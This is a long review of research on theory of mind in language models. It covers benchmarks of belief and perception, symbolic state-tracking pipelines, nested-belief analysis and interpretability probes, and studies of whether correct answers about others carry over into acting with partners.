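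The question about one's own materials helps estimate how much of the first-person gap concerns other minds, because the model has all of its own feedback and doesn't need to understand anyone else to answer. Models still got nearly half of these questions wrong, and did only 7 points worse on the questions about others. This suggests that much of the gap has other causes, and Fan and colleagues' examples support this. In one, an agent with 12 planks uses four to make a crafting table, and the model answers that the agent still has 12. The researchers also checked the right answers against the game's inventory. A question about what the model "believes" Jack has is therefore about what Jack actually has, and a reasonable answer based on incomplete evidence could be marked wrong.

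Models did make one mistake about other agents, which was to treat a stated plan as a completed action. They often credited an agent with the three logs it had said it would collect, although it later mentioned having two.

In the third-person part, models averaged 84% on the group's goal and between 55% and 69% on the different questions about who did what. This resembles Gao and colleagues' result, and the same doubt applies. A viewer can often tell that people are building a boat without following what any one of them knows. The subtitles also contain the agents' conversation, so models may answer correctly with little use of the images.

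### Where does the other person think I am?

*SoMi-ToM* mostly leaves out what each agent can physically see. Zhou and Kong (2026) focus on this in *Beyond the Cartesian Illusion*. Their videos come from a camera worn by one person, A. The model has to infer where a second person, B, thinks A is, for example in front of B and to the left. This second-order question depends on which way B is facing. If B has turned away, B can only judge A's position by sound.

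Zhou and Kong compare asking Gemini directly with a procedure in two stages. In the first stage, Gemini 2.5 Pro watches the video and records where B is and which way B faces. In the second, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, a text model, uses those notes to work out B's view. It follows a simple rule:

B can see A if |α| ≤ Φ/2

Here α is the angle between the direction B faces and the direction from B to A, and Φ is the width of B's field of view. If Φ is 120°, B can see A at 40° to one side of where B is looking but not at 100°, where the model has to rely on sound and on how A has moved.

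Gemini alone was right 34.4% of the time, little better than guessing on questions with three or four options. The two-stage procedure raised accuracy to 50.7%. The improvement was largest when neither person could see the other, from 21.2% to 47.7%. Gemini alone scored 55.7% when both could see each other.

Zhou and Kong conclude that models wrongly assume everybody shares one complete view of the scene, which is the "Cartesian illusion" of the title. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because the two-stage procedure adds both a second model and the rule about what B can see, and either could be responsible for the gain. Sound should matter most when B cannot see A, but it added less than one point in the scenes where neither saw the other and slightly lowered the overall score. The answer key comes from existing annotations of where people are, and it apparently counts A's true direction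 as B's belief. If so, B is never mistaken, and the task is closer to level 2 perspective taking than to false belief.

The first-stage result may be the more useful one. From video alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified which way B was facing only 59.7% of the time, and adding sound reduced this to 50.9%. If the notes record the wrong direction, even perfect reasoning about B's beliefs can't make up for the error.

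## Do the failures concern minds, or keeping track of events?

A model can get a question about somebody's belief wrong for reasons that have little to do with beliefs, as Gemini did when it misjudged which way B was facing. In the Sally-Anne story, a model might misread a sentence and conclude that Sally moved the marble herself. It might read every sentence correctly but lose track of whether Sally was in the room when Anne opened the basket. Or it might know what happened and who was there, but still not work out that Sally will look in the basket. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* treats these as errors of parsing, state tracking and belief reasoning. Its researchers built a system, PDDL-MIND, to find out which type of error lowers models' accuracy the most.

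### Handing the record to a program

PDDL-MIND uses the Planning Domain Definition Language, a notation in which every action has conditions that must hold beforehand and effects that hold afterwards. The researchers wrote one short set of rules for all the stories. To open a cupboard, for example, a person must be where the cupboard is. Afterwards the cupboard is open and the person has seen everything in it. When somebody speaks, everyone present has heard it. The system then handles each question in four steps:

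1. A language model translates the starting situation into the notation.
2. The model translates the story into a list of actions, such as Karen opening the microwave.
3. A program carries out the actions in order, skips any whose conditions don't hold, and lists what each person has seen and heard so far.
4. The model reasons from this record to an answer.

The researchers ran GPT-4o on the household stories in MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM and the conversations in FANToM. They also tried a reduced version in which the model translated the story but no program carried out the actions, and another in which the model had to write the rules as well as translate the story.

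| GPT-4o, % right | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | 61.4 | 41.8 | 45.3 |
| Model writes its own rules | 74.9 | 78.9 | 69.7 |
| Fixed rules, no program | 77.4 | 79.6 | 74.7 |
| Full PDDL-MIND | 88.3 | 88.8 | 78.5 or 80.0 |
| People | 82.5 | 93.5 | 87.5 |

The paper gives two figures for the full system on *FANToM*, 80.0% and 78.5%. The second is probably correct, because the paper describes the 80.0% as an average over two kinds of question, and GPT-4o scored 72.9% and 76.6% on those. The paper also treats the human score of 87.5% as an average over single questions, but *FANToM* lists it under its all-correct score, so the real gap between GPT-4o and people is wider than the table shows.

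On MuMA-ToM, most of the improvement came from translating the story into fixed actions, which raised GPT-4o's score by 38 points. Having the program carry out those actions added another nine. GPT-4o did the translating itself, so it could evidently read the stories well enough. Its poor score with ordinary prompting must have another cause, such as trying to read, track events and reason all at once.

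The researchers inspected 40 questions that the full system still got wrong, 20 from each household test. They attributed 13 errors to parsing or tracking and 27 to reasoning. In one of the tracking or parsing errors, David opens a kitchen cabinet, but GPT-4o had recorded the cabinet as a place instead of an object, so the program skipped the action and the record left out what David saw inside. In one of the reasoning errors, Karen opens a microwave, sees a bag of chips and closes the door. The record was correct, but when asked whether she was looking for chips or a remote control, GPT-4o chose the chips, even though somebody who wanted them would have taken them.

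These 40 cases are weak evidence about why GPT-4o failed without the system, because the system had already removed most of the errors. The label "reasoning" is also broad. It includes Karen's case, where GPT-4o could be wrong about what she wants even if it were right about everything she believes.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Social World Models*, found nearly the opposite split. They had a model turn each story into a structured record of the scene and of what each person observed and did, then answer from both the story and the record. Of 64 wrong answers by OpenAI's o1 on a reworded version of ToMi, they attributed 80% to mistakes in the record and 8% to reasoning alone. The tests, models and records differ, and the proportions depend on what the record includes. This one can also include people's beliefs and goals, so some of the 80% may be mistaken inferences about beliefs.

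### Is a record of what people saw only bookkeeping?

*Algorithmic Primitives* concludes that these benchmarks mainly penalize unreliable parsing and state tracking, not weak belief reasoning. Whether that is right depends on what counts as state tracking. Recording where people and objects are counts under any definition. But the record also covers what each person has seen and heard, and the rules that fill in that part answer the percept question before the model starts to reason. To know that Karen saw the chips, a reader has to consider what someone who opens a microwave can see. With PDDL-MIND, a rule does this for GPT-4o.

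The scores on separate kinds of question suggest that this part of the record matters a good deal:

| GPT-4o, % right | Step-by-step prompting | PDDL-MIND |
|---|---|---|
| MMToM-QA: what does she believe? | 85.3 | 91.0 |
| MMToM-QA: what is she looking for? | 43.5 | 85.7 |
| MuMA-ToM: belief | 57.8 | 88.7 |
| MuMA-ToM: social goal | 31.1 | 92.0 |
| FANToM: who has access to this fact? | 27.1 | 72.9 |
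| FANToM: who can answer this question? | 25.9 | 76.6 |

On *FANToM*, the scores that rose by 46 and 51 points were for questions about who knows something, and a list of what each person heard nearly answers those questions. If the overall *FANToM* average weights its three kinds of question equally, GPT-4o's score on the belief questions rose only from about 83% to 86%. On MMToM-QA, most of the gain came from questions about goals. Ignoring an object is evidence of what a person wants only if she has seen it, as with the student who walked past the Korean food truck.

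A fairer test of the conclusion would give the model two versions of the record, one with only locations and one that adds what people saw and heard. If locations alone produced most of the gain, the benchmarks would mostly be testing the ability to keep track of events. The published comparisons don't include this test, and the researchers caution that the gains may partly reflect how well their rules match the benchmarks.

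PDDL-MIND's results also seem to conflict with Jung and colleagues' 2024 result, in which a correct list of who perceived each sentence barely changed the average score on false-belief questions. The conflict is smaller when similar questions are compared, since PDDL-MIND added only six points to GPT-4o's belief score on MMToM-QA. The rest is probably because PDDL-MIND leaves the model less to do. With Jung and colleagues' lists, the model still had to find the last relevant event that Lucas perceived and ignore the later ones, whereas PDDL-MIND's program has already collected what each person saw, in order. When Jung and colleagues had a program delete whatever Lucas missed, the models they tested did very well too.

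Both studies found that models improve when a program determines what information an agent has. Jung and colleagues treat this step as part of inferring beliefs from perceptions, while *Algorithmic Primitives* counts it as state tracking. Much of the disagreement over whether the failures concern minds is about how to classify this step.

### How far can rules go without a model?

*UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, 2026) tested a program that answers the questions without a language model. One of its hand-written rules is that somebody who doesn't observe a change keeps the belief they had before. The program got 100% on ToMi, 93.7% on MuMA-ToM and 91.3% on MMToM-QA. Qian and colleagues refined it on the test stories, though not on the answers, so it may exploit regularities in how the stories are written. They warn that tests of this kind may overestimate how much theory of mind a model has.

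The warning is fair, but the result does not mean that ToMi tests something other than belief. To pass the Sally-Anne task, a child has to grasp the same rule, that people go on believing what they last saw. An arithmetic test still measures arithmetic in children even though a calculator can pass it. The program does show that a model could score 100% on ToMi with a few rules that work only for one type of story.

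By contrast, the same program scored 6.75% on BigToM, far below the 50% expected from guessing. It apparently could not interpret most of the stories, whose wording varies too much for fixed rules. *Mind the Perspective* reports that GPT-5.4 correctly answered 99% of 400 BigToM questions about beliefs with step-by-step prompting alone. Whatever language models do on these stories is more flexible than the program's rules.

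A strong 2026 model can evidently keep an accurate record of events itself if an outside procedure organizes the work. Qian and colleagues asked models to write out a ledger of the events, observations, beliefs and goals before answering. GPT-5.4's average over five tests rose from 72.6% to 77.7%, but its MuMA-ToM score fell by 11 points, and the average for the much smaller Qwen3-8B fell from 51.9% to 37.8%. *Mind the Perspective* had better results with RecToM, a procedure that takes the model through the story one event at a time. RecToM normally uses a program to update the facts after each event. When GPT-5.4 made the updates instead, its scores on three tests did not change. Leaving out the written facts lowered its score by seven points on Hi-ToM, a test of beliefs about other people's beliefs.

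### A bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate"

A correct answer may also come from a shortcut, such as recognizing a familiar type of story. This worry became prominent in early 2023, after Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 solved classic false-belief tasks about as well as nine-year-olds. In one of his stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She reads the label but can't see inside. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability to the correct answer, that she believes the bag is full of chocolate.

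Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made small changes that should alter the answer:

| Change to the story | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend she believes has told her it holds popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

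An extra space between two sentences also changed GPT-3.5's answer. When Ullman asked what Sam loves eating instead of what she believes, the model favoured popcorn for the transparent bag, but adding the space made it favour chocolate.

Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than the average score. If a machine gets a hundred products like 5 × 5 right but fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody should conclude that it is 99% of the way to multiplication. The failure suggests that it memorized the answers. The argument works best when the hard case needs only the same ability as the easy ones, and not all of Ullman's changes meet that standard. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) altered stories one small step at a time in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, and found that models often fail on the transparent bag because they don't infer that somebody who sees a transparent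 container recognizes what is in it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes later work in which spelling out such implications removed many of the errors. A model that needs this help lacks common sense about transparent containers, but may reason well enough about beliefs once that gap is filled.

In another of Ullman's variations, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves. Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves too, and then both men come back. When asked where Mark thinks the cat is, GPT-3.5 gave the basket a probability of 99%, although Mark had moved the cat himself. This error is harder to explain by a lack of knowledge about containers. GPT-3.5 more likely repeated the usual answer to such stories, regardless of whom the question was about.

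Kosinski's stories also had the same weakness as SimpleToM's, since somebody holds a false belief in all of them. In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) added versions in which the label is accurate and up to four of Ullman's changes per story, making a set of 183 questions. They tested 15 models on this set and five other tasks. The models did worse on the changed stories, and Shapira and colleagues concluded that the models relied on shallow heuristics, though they found some real ability. On a test of recognizing tactless remarks, the best model did worse than always giving the most common answer.

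### Do reasoning models avoid these traps?

Current models may have seen Ullman's stories in training, so *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) uses new ones written on the same principles, with one story and two questions for each of seven changes. It tests GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 mini, and runs Claude both with and without extended reasoning. Claude earned full marks on ten of the 14 questions with extended reasoning and 70% on the same ten without it. The other three models earned between 85% and 90% on those ten.

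The remaining four questions were about two stories in which someone comes back to a room. In one, the containers are transparent. In the other, somebody has moved a flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase. In both stories, a person who looks around would see the object at once. Only GPT-5 earned any marks on these questions, getting half marks on the two about transparent containers.

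De Haan and colleagues suggest that a reader has to picture these scenes to notice that the object is in plain view, and that models find this hard. They doubt that models simply match patterns, because that would not explain the models' progress on other tests. For these two stories, though, pattern matching is the simpler explanation. When reasoning, all four models correctly answered what a person believes is in a transparent container with a misleading label, so they can work out that people see through transparent material. The stories they failed also involve somebody who leaves and returns, as in the Sally-Anne task, and Claude, reasoning about the flower, described the problem as "a classic false belief task".

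The gains elsewhere are real, but they were measured on few questions and the scoring was lenient. A model earned half marks if it gave a wrong answer and corrected itself when asked why. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach, rather than giving them a new kind of theory of mind.

More reasoning can also make a model too ready to attribute false beliefs. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), who ran OpenAI's o3-mini at three levels of effort on the reworded ToMi:

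| o3-mini's effort | False-belief questions right (%) | True-belief questions right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.5 | 65.5 |
| Medium | 90.5 | 38.5 |
| High | 99.5 | 28.5 |

Testing only false beliefs would suggest that reasoning had nearly solved the task. The pattern is not universal, since o1's score on true beliefs rose from 37% to 49% with more effort. Errors in ToMi's answer key may partly explain the low scores. In *Beyond Belief Nesting*, You, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote a program to solve the second-order questions in the original ToMi. Its answers matched the key on every question that ToMi classes as requiring theory of mind, but on only 68% of the rest. If the key is wrong that often on the reworded version too, even a perfect model would lose about a third of the marks on true beliefs, but o3-mini at high effort lost more than twice that.

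### Nested questions that need no nesting

You and colleagues focused mainly on a different shortcut. Tests often treat a question as harder if it nests more people's beliefs, as in "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is?" That question has three levels, so its nominal order is three. But if all three watched somebody put the cake in the cupboard and nothing has happened since, the answer is just where the cake is.

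To measure how many levels a question really requires, You and colleagues take the chain of people one step at a time. For each step, they find the latest event that settles the answer. The effective order, r, is the number of different events they find:

r = |{s₁, s₂, ..., s_k}|

Here k is the number of people in the chain, and s_j is the event that settles the question about the first j of them. Suppose Amy and Ben both see the cake in the cupboard. Amy leaves, and Ben moves it to the fridge without her knowing. Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is? The event they watched together settles both what Amy thinks and what she thinks Ben thinks, so the effective order is 1. A model that ignores Ben will still answer "the cupboard".

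Now suppose that Ben leaves instead, and Amy moves the cake. Amy knows where the cake is because she moved it, but she thinks Ben still believes it is where they both saw it earlier. The effective order is therefore 2, and ignoring Ben's belief gives the wrong answer, "the fridge".

Most of the questions that You and colleagues checked resemble the first version. At each test's highest level, the effective order matched the nominal order for 36.2% of questions in ToMi, 6.6% in a newer test called ExploreToM and 2.5% in Hi-ToM. For 85% of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions, the right answer matched either the answer to a shorter question or the object's true location. RecToM's perfect score on Hi-ToM with GPT-5.4 is therefore weak evidence that the model can follow four levels of belief.

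You and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions of their own, from first to fifth order, in which every level depends on a different event. Four frontier models from 2026 answered them without extended reasoning:

| % right | 1st order | 2nd order | 4th order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 32.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 16.0 |
| Average of four models | 73.5 | 44.6 | 20.0 |

With extended reasoning, accuracy at fourth order averaged 60.5%. Twenty people answering the same kind of question got 6.7% right at fourth order, and 41.7% on comparison questions that allowed a shortcut. The people could not reread the stories while answering, so these figures don't establish that models do better than people. But the low human scores do mean that failing at fourth order is no sign of lacking theory of mind. Failures at second order are more informative.

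You and colleagues also split the work between a model and a program. The model records each event, who witnessed it and who knew that others had witnessed it, and the program follows the chain of people through these records. With extended reasoning, this raised the average score on fourth-order questions to 83.2%. On a set of 90 questions, the program got 73.1% right from the models' records and 100% from correct ones, so all the errors came from the records. A record of who knew that somebody else was watching already describes what people think about one another, so it would be misleading to call these tracking errors.

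### What happens inside the model?

Researchers can also look for beliefs in a model's internal activity. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* used probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a particular fact from that activity. It applied them to attention heads, which move information from one part of a text to another. Probes on many heads could predict whether a statement was true according to the whole story. Probes on most heads were no better than a baseline at predicting whether the main character believed it, but a few heads allowed a probe to do both. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found similar heads in LLaVA-Next-Video, a model that takes video as input.

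These results are evidence against the idea that models represent only the true state of the world. They are weaker evidence that models represent beliefs themselves, because in matched stories like BigToM's, one sentence about whether Noor saw the swap determines what she believes, and a probe might succeed by detecting that sentence.

To find out which parts of a story models use to answer nested questions, You and colleagues tested two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. They blocked the part of the input containing the question and answer from drawing on one paragraph of the story, and measured how much less probable the model's answer became. When the answer was correct, blocking the paragraph with the deciding event made it far less probable, by a factor of over 100,000 on average for Qwen. Blocking random paragraphs made almost no difference, so the correct answers did depend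 on the right event.

Many wrong answers were correct answers to a shorter question, including 75% of Gemma's errors and 50% of Qwen's at fourth order. In these cases, the paragraph that mattered most was usually the one that settles the shorter question, and blocking the paragraph that settles the full question had almost no effect. The models read a real event correctly, but it was the wrong event for the perspective in the question. This looks more like a failure to reason about one person's view of another than a failure to follow the story.

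The experiments don't show how the models combine perspectives. You et al. replaced the models' internal activity at one person's name with activity from a question about someone else, and found that information about each person mostly travelled straight to the end of the question without passing through the other names. This gives no sign that the models build Amy's view first and then Ben's view within it, but it doesn't rule that out. Both models answered without extended reasoning. A model that first writes out several paragraphs of reasoning can work through the chain of people in that text, and its errors may arise there instead.

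## Does answering correctly carry over to acting with others?

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, had language models play 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. The models learned to predict that move almost perfectly, but several kept choosing Rock, Paper and Scissors about equally often instead of settling on the winning move.

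Riemer and colleagues call the ability to predict others "literal theory of mind", and the ability to adapt one's behaviour to them "functional theory of mind". Questions about percepts and beliefs test the literal kind. ToM-SSI's intention questions and SimpleToM's behaviour questions do too, because the model only has to predict what somebody else will do and never has to act.

Riemer and colleagues call most theory-of-mind benchmarks "broken" because people may take a high score as evidence that a model will deal sensibly with others, although the test covered only its answers about them. Researchers took these tests from psychology, where a right answer is a fair guide to conduct. A child who can tell where Sally will look can normally use that knowledge in a game of hide-and-seek. Language models are less consistent, and a model's prediction may have no effect on what it does next. *Agentic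 Large Language Models* (2026) also calls this problem the "knowing-doing gap". Riemer and colleagues accept, though, that answers are enough when a person makes the decisions and only wants the model's insight.

### Regret in Rock, Paper, Scissors

Riemer and colleagues measure functional theory of mind by regret, the reward a player misses by not making the best reply to this particular opponent:

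regret = Σ (r*_t − r_t)

Here r_t is the player's reward in round t, r*_t is the reward the best possible play would have earned, and Σ sums over the rounds. A win earns 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against an opponent that always plays Rock, Paper earns 1 every round and random play averages 0, so random play has a regret of 1 per round on average. Riemer and colleagues also calculated the regret each model would have had if it had played the best reply to its own predictions.

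| | Moves predicted correctly (%) | Regret per round if it had followed its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B (reasoning) | 63.7 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Llama 2 played hardly better than random, although it could have won nearly every round by acting on its own predictions. The reasoning model played very well, even though it often predicted the wrong move.

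The models made their predictions and their moves in separate prompts, so showing a model its own prediction before it moves might help. This cut Mixtral's regret from 0.88 per round with a question-and-answer prompt to 0.64, but following its predictions would have cut it to 0.12. (The 0.54 in the table comes from another kind of prompt.) Llama 3 70B still had a regret of 0.24 per round when the prompt stated the opponent's actual next move. That left nothing to infer about the opponent, so the remaining errors must have another cause. Riemer and colleagues attribute them to the difficulty of reasoning over a long record of rounds and payoffs.

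Regret therefore includes mistakes unrelated to other minds. An agent can also have low regret without reasoning about minds, as the simple program does by keeping only a table of past moves and rewards. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they define the ability by what an agent does, not how it does it. But an opponent that always plays Rock has no mistaken belief or missing information to reason about, so this game cannot test whether a model acts on what another agent knows.

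### What success can hide

As in the design studio, questions can show where a model's reasoning went wrong, which a task score usually can't. *ToMAS* (2026), a theory-of-mind test based on real failures in groups of AI agents, similarly argues that developers need to understand why coordination breaks down before they can train models to do better.

A model can also act correctly without knowing what the other agent wants. In *Who Sees What?*, Annese, Patania and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o3-mini fetch objects for a director whose requests sometimes fitted two objects, such as a gold shirt and a silver one. In two of the seven set-ups, both agents could see both objects, so o3-mini should have asked which one the director wanted. When the right object was close by, o3-mini took it first in all 35 attempts, without asking. When the wrong object was close by, it took the right one first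 in only one of 35. It probably just took the nearest object that fitted the request, which would have looked like perfect performance if only the first set-up had been tested.

### Few messages and closed rooms

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares acting with answering on the same 300 tasks, set in a simulated 3D household. Most involve two or three agents. Each agent can enter only some rooms, can send only a few messages and has private information, such as which cabinet an object belongs on. In 57% of the tasks, some agents cannot contact each other directly. An agent that knows the right cabinet may have to realize that a partner doesn't, and pass this on in time through another agent.

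Juneja and colleagues first ran every task with all the private information shared with every agent, and rejected any task the agents still failed. Failures in the real test should therefore come from the unequal information. At the end of each run, the agents answered questions about one another's knowledge, such as what state another agent thinks the fridge is in.

On the hard set, none of the seven models completed any task in all three attempts, but they answered an average of 45.0% of the questions correctly. Those figures use different standards, because the first requires three successes in a row. The table uses the average over single attempts for both:

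| % right | Standard: task | Standard: questions | Hard: task | Hard: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| Average of seven models | 18.7 | 19.1 | 5.2 | 45.0 |

The hard tasks still show a 40-point gap between answering and acting. The standard tasks show no gap on average, and both Gemini models acted better than they answered. The way the hard set was made probably explains part of this difference. An AI agent wrote the tasks after seeing examples, and for the hard set, more of those examples were tasks that earlier models had failed to complete. This favours tasks that are hard to carry out, but not ones with hard questions. The percentages also suggest that only 40 tasks from each set were used, and missing runs from three of the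 models count as failures.

Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor coordination over who knew what. In one, an agent sent the number of the right cabinet only after its partners had used up their messages and put the object on the wrong cabinet. In another, the only agent that knew which table to use wrote first to a partner it couldn't reach, then sent an irrelevant fact to the one it could reach. The agent in each case may have misjudged what its partner knew, or it may have judged correctly and planned badly. We can't tell which from its answers to the questions, because they come at the end, when the agent may have learned things it didn't know when it had to act.

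*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller task, which makes the cause easier to find. Two players have to choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. Suppose a nurse and a chef see *syringe*, *saucepan*, *gloves* and *time*. If each knows the other's job, *gloves* is the natural choice. If only the nurse knows both jobs, she should choose *saucepan*, since the chef has no reason to think of nursing. If neither knows the other's job, both should choose *time*.

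Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word nearly every time in the first two cases. Most of the other 13 models did so in only 20–30% of games in the second case, where random choices would succeed about 6% of the time. In the third case, even Gemini did poorly unless the prompt told it to consider what its partner knew. The models' written reasoning suggests that they often confused their own knowledge with their partner's, the kind of error that belief questions can detect. Gemini's lead is a little uncertain because it also wrote the word lists and judged the reasoning.

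### Helping or misleading a treasure hunter

*Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) tested 11 fairly small vision-language models on a task that also involves movement and gaze. Two characters, a guide and a searcher, are in a virtual room with two boxes, one of which contains money. The guide knows which, and the prompt tells it to either help or mislead the searcher. For ten rounds, they take turns moving, turning and changing their facial expressions, and they talk every third round. After the tenth round, the box nearer to the searcher opens.

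In half the trials, the guide's prompt includes an instruction to consider what the searcher believes. A competitive guide that does this should steer the searcher to the empty box, while one that doesn't should walk straight to the money and reveal its location. The models did not reliably show this difference between trials with and without the instruction.

Yan and colleagues found that most guides moved and looked in no consistent direction. InternVL 14B did give clear signals when it was helping, but the searcher's final choice was almost unrelated to them. Some models also tended to choose the same box whatever the guide did, which is right about half the time by chance.

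The results show poor social behaviour in small models, but they don't measure a gap between the models' answers and their actions, because the study didn't score answers to questions about belief. The prompt also supplied a structured record of beliefs and observations. The study therefore doesn't confirm the title's suggestion that the models had the right beliefs and didn't act on them. Nobody tested people on the task.

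A hybrid system with a built-in component for reasoning about others did succeed in every condition. Yan and colleagues take this as a sign that an explicit link from beliefs to actions may be enough. Its success at misleading is odd, though, because the guide's movement and gaze still mostly pointed towards the money, and the searcher tended to go the other way. The searcher may have distrusted accurate signals rather than believed false ones.

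### Giving somebody a false belief

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reverses the Sally-Anne task. The model has to achieve a goal, such as making Liam believe that Ava is in the break room when she isn't. It can move objects, change their state and send people in and out of rooms, but it can't persuade anyone by talking. One solution is to put Liam and Ava in the break room together, send Liam away and then send Ava somewhere else. Harder tasks combine up to three goals or concern what one person believes about another's belief.

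GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat people. The 40 human participants did 15 tasks each, using a click-and-drag display. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 were clearly worse than people, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not. People's success rates varied less than GPT-5's between settings such as a hospital and a hotel.

This is better evidence than Rock, Paper, Scissors of whether a model tracks other minds, because a model that ignored what people see would usually fail. But the characters obey every instruction and have no plans of their own, so a model could do well by following a simple recipe of showing someone a thing, sending them out, and then changing it. That recipe could fail with real colleagues, who might walk back in on their own.

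### Does good teamwork require understanding a partner?

Agents can also work together well by reacting to what they see. Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, had two language-model agents, a robot and a simulated human, carry out 1,000 household tasks such as moving plates to the kitchen. The agents couldn't send messages. The researchers switched three kinds of help on and off:

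- **Observing:** while in the same room, each agent sees what its partner is doing, such as picking up an apple.
- **Sharing:** while in the same room, the agents pool what they know about where objects are.
- **Predicting:** each agent has to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own.

The study tested all eight combinations of observing, sharing and predicting with four models. Observing reduced unnecessary work for every model, from 38.2% to 28.1% for DeepSeek V3.2. Sharing mostly saved time, by up to 25%. Predicting lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons, although it led agents to mention their partners much more often in their reasoning. Without observing or sharing, predicting lowered DeepSeek's success rate from 82.3% to 75.2%.

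Szlatincsán and colleagues suspect that agents relied on wrong predictions and left jobs undone because they expected their partner to do them. Another possible reason is that predicting left less room for planning, since the reasoning, the prediction and the agent's own action all had to fit into 250 tokens.

Correct predictions were also less impressive than they looked. When an agent makes a prediction, its partner is usually in the middle of something. If the partner is carrying a cup to a table, its current action is walking and its next one is putting the cup down. The lenient score accepts either answer, while the strict score accepts only the next action. The choice made a large difference to how much observing seemed to help Llama 3.1 70B:

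| Change in accuracy from observing the partner (percentage points) | Lenient score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| Robot predicts human, limited view | +14.4 | +7.2 |
| Human predicts robot, limited view | +14.0 | +6.4 |
| Robot predicts human, full knowledge of objects | +8.6 | −0.3 |
| Human predicts robot, full knowledge of objects | +6.6 | −2.8 |

The figures cover only the type of action, such as walking or picking something up. When the agents already knew where everything was, observing made them better at naming what their partner was visibly doing but no better at predicting what it would do next.

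Szlatincsán and colleagues therefore warn against treating better coordination, frequent mentions of a partner or success under the lenient score as proof that an agent attributes mental states. DeepSeek's results support this warning. It completed the most tasks, but when it could neither observe nor share, its robot was the worst at predicting its partner, even under the lenient score. The researchers did not ask the agents what their partners believed, so the experiment does not rule out that the agents had some idea.

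### What does a question score predict?

Slater and colleagues' tasks allow the most direct comparison, because each has a matching question version. The model reads a story in which the goal comes about and answers a question about each part of it. It passes only if every answer is right. On the 440 false-belief tasks, the paired results work out as follows:

| % | All questions right | Goal achieved | Goal achieved when questions right | Goal achieved when a question wrong |
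|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.8 | 79.5 | 81.7 | 72.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7 | 47.5 | 51.5 | 30.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9 | 36.4 | 37.6 | 31.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1 | 33.6 | 35.7 | 22.9 |

A very low question score did predict failure at acting: two older models, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku, passed 10% or less of the question versions and achieved one goal between them in 880 attempts. The other four models had question scores within eight points of each other, but their success at acting ranged from 34% to 80%, and the one with the highest question score had the lowest success rate.

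On individual tasks, models that answered the questions correctly were somewhat more likely to succeed, but GPT-5 usually achieved the goal even when it got a question wrong. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents may make them better at tasks that require them to act. GPT-5 could also choose its own way to reach the goal, which may have been simpler than the events in the story it was asked about.

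In *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) supplied models with the agents' beliefs in household tasks where the agents had different information, much as Jung and colleagues had supplied percepts. Qwen-27B's success rate rose from 55.0% to 75.0%, so inferring beliefs wrongly or not at all explains only some of its failures. The smaller Qwen-4B correctly answered every question about the beliefs it received but completed only 20.0% of the tasks. On a separate set of scheduling problems, Claude identified every agent's beliefs correctly but produced the best plan in only 67.9% of cases.

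A low question score is therefore a reason to expect trouble in jobs that depend on knowing what others know, at least if the questions resemble the job. A high score doesn't predict good conduct, because a model also has to plan, decide whom to tell, and tell them in time. Finding out how a model will behave with colleagues requires testing it on shared tasks with similar limits on what each agent sees and hears. Questions can then help explain the failures. They are best put to a copy of the model at the moment of each decision, so that answering them doesn't change what the original does.
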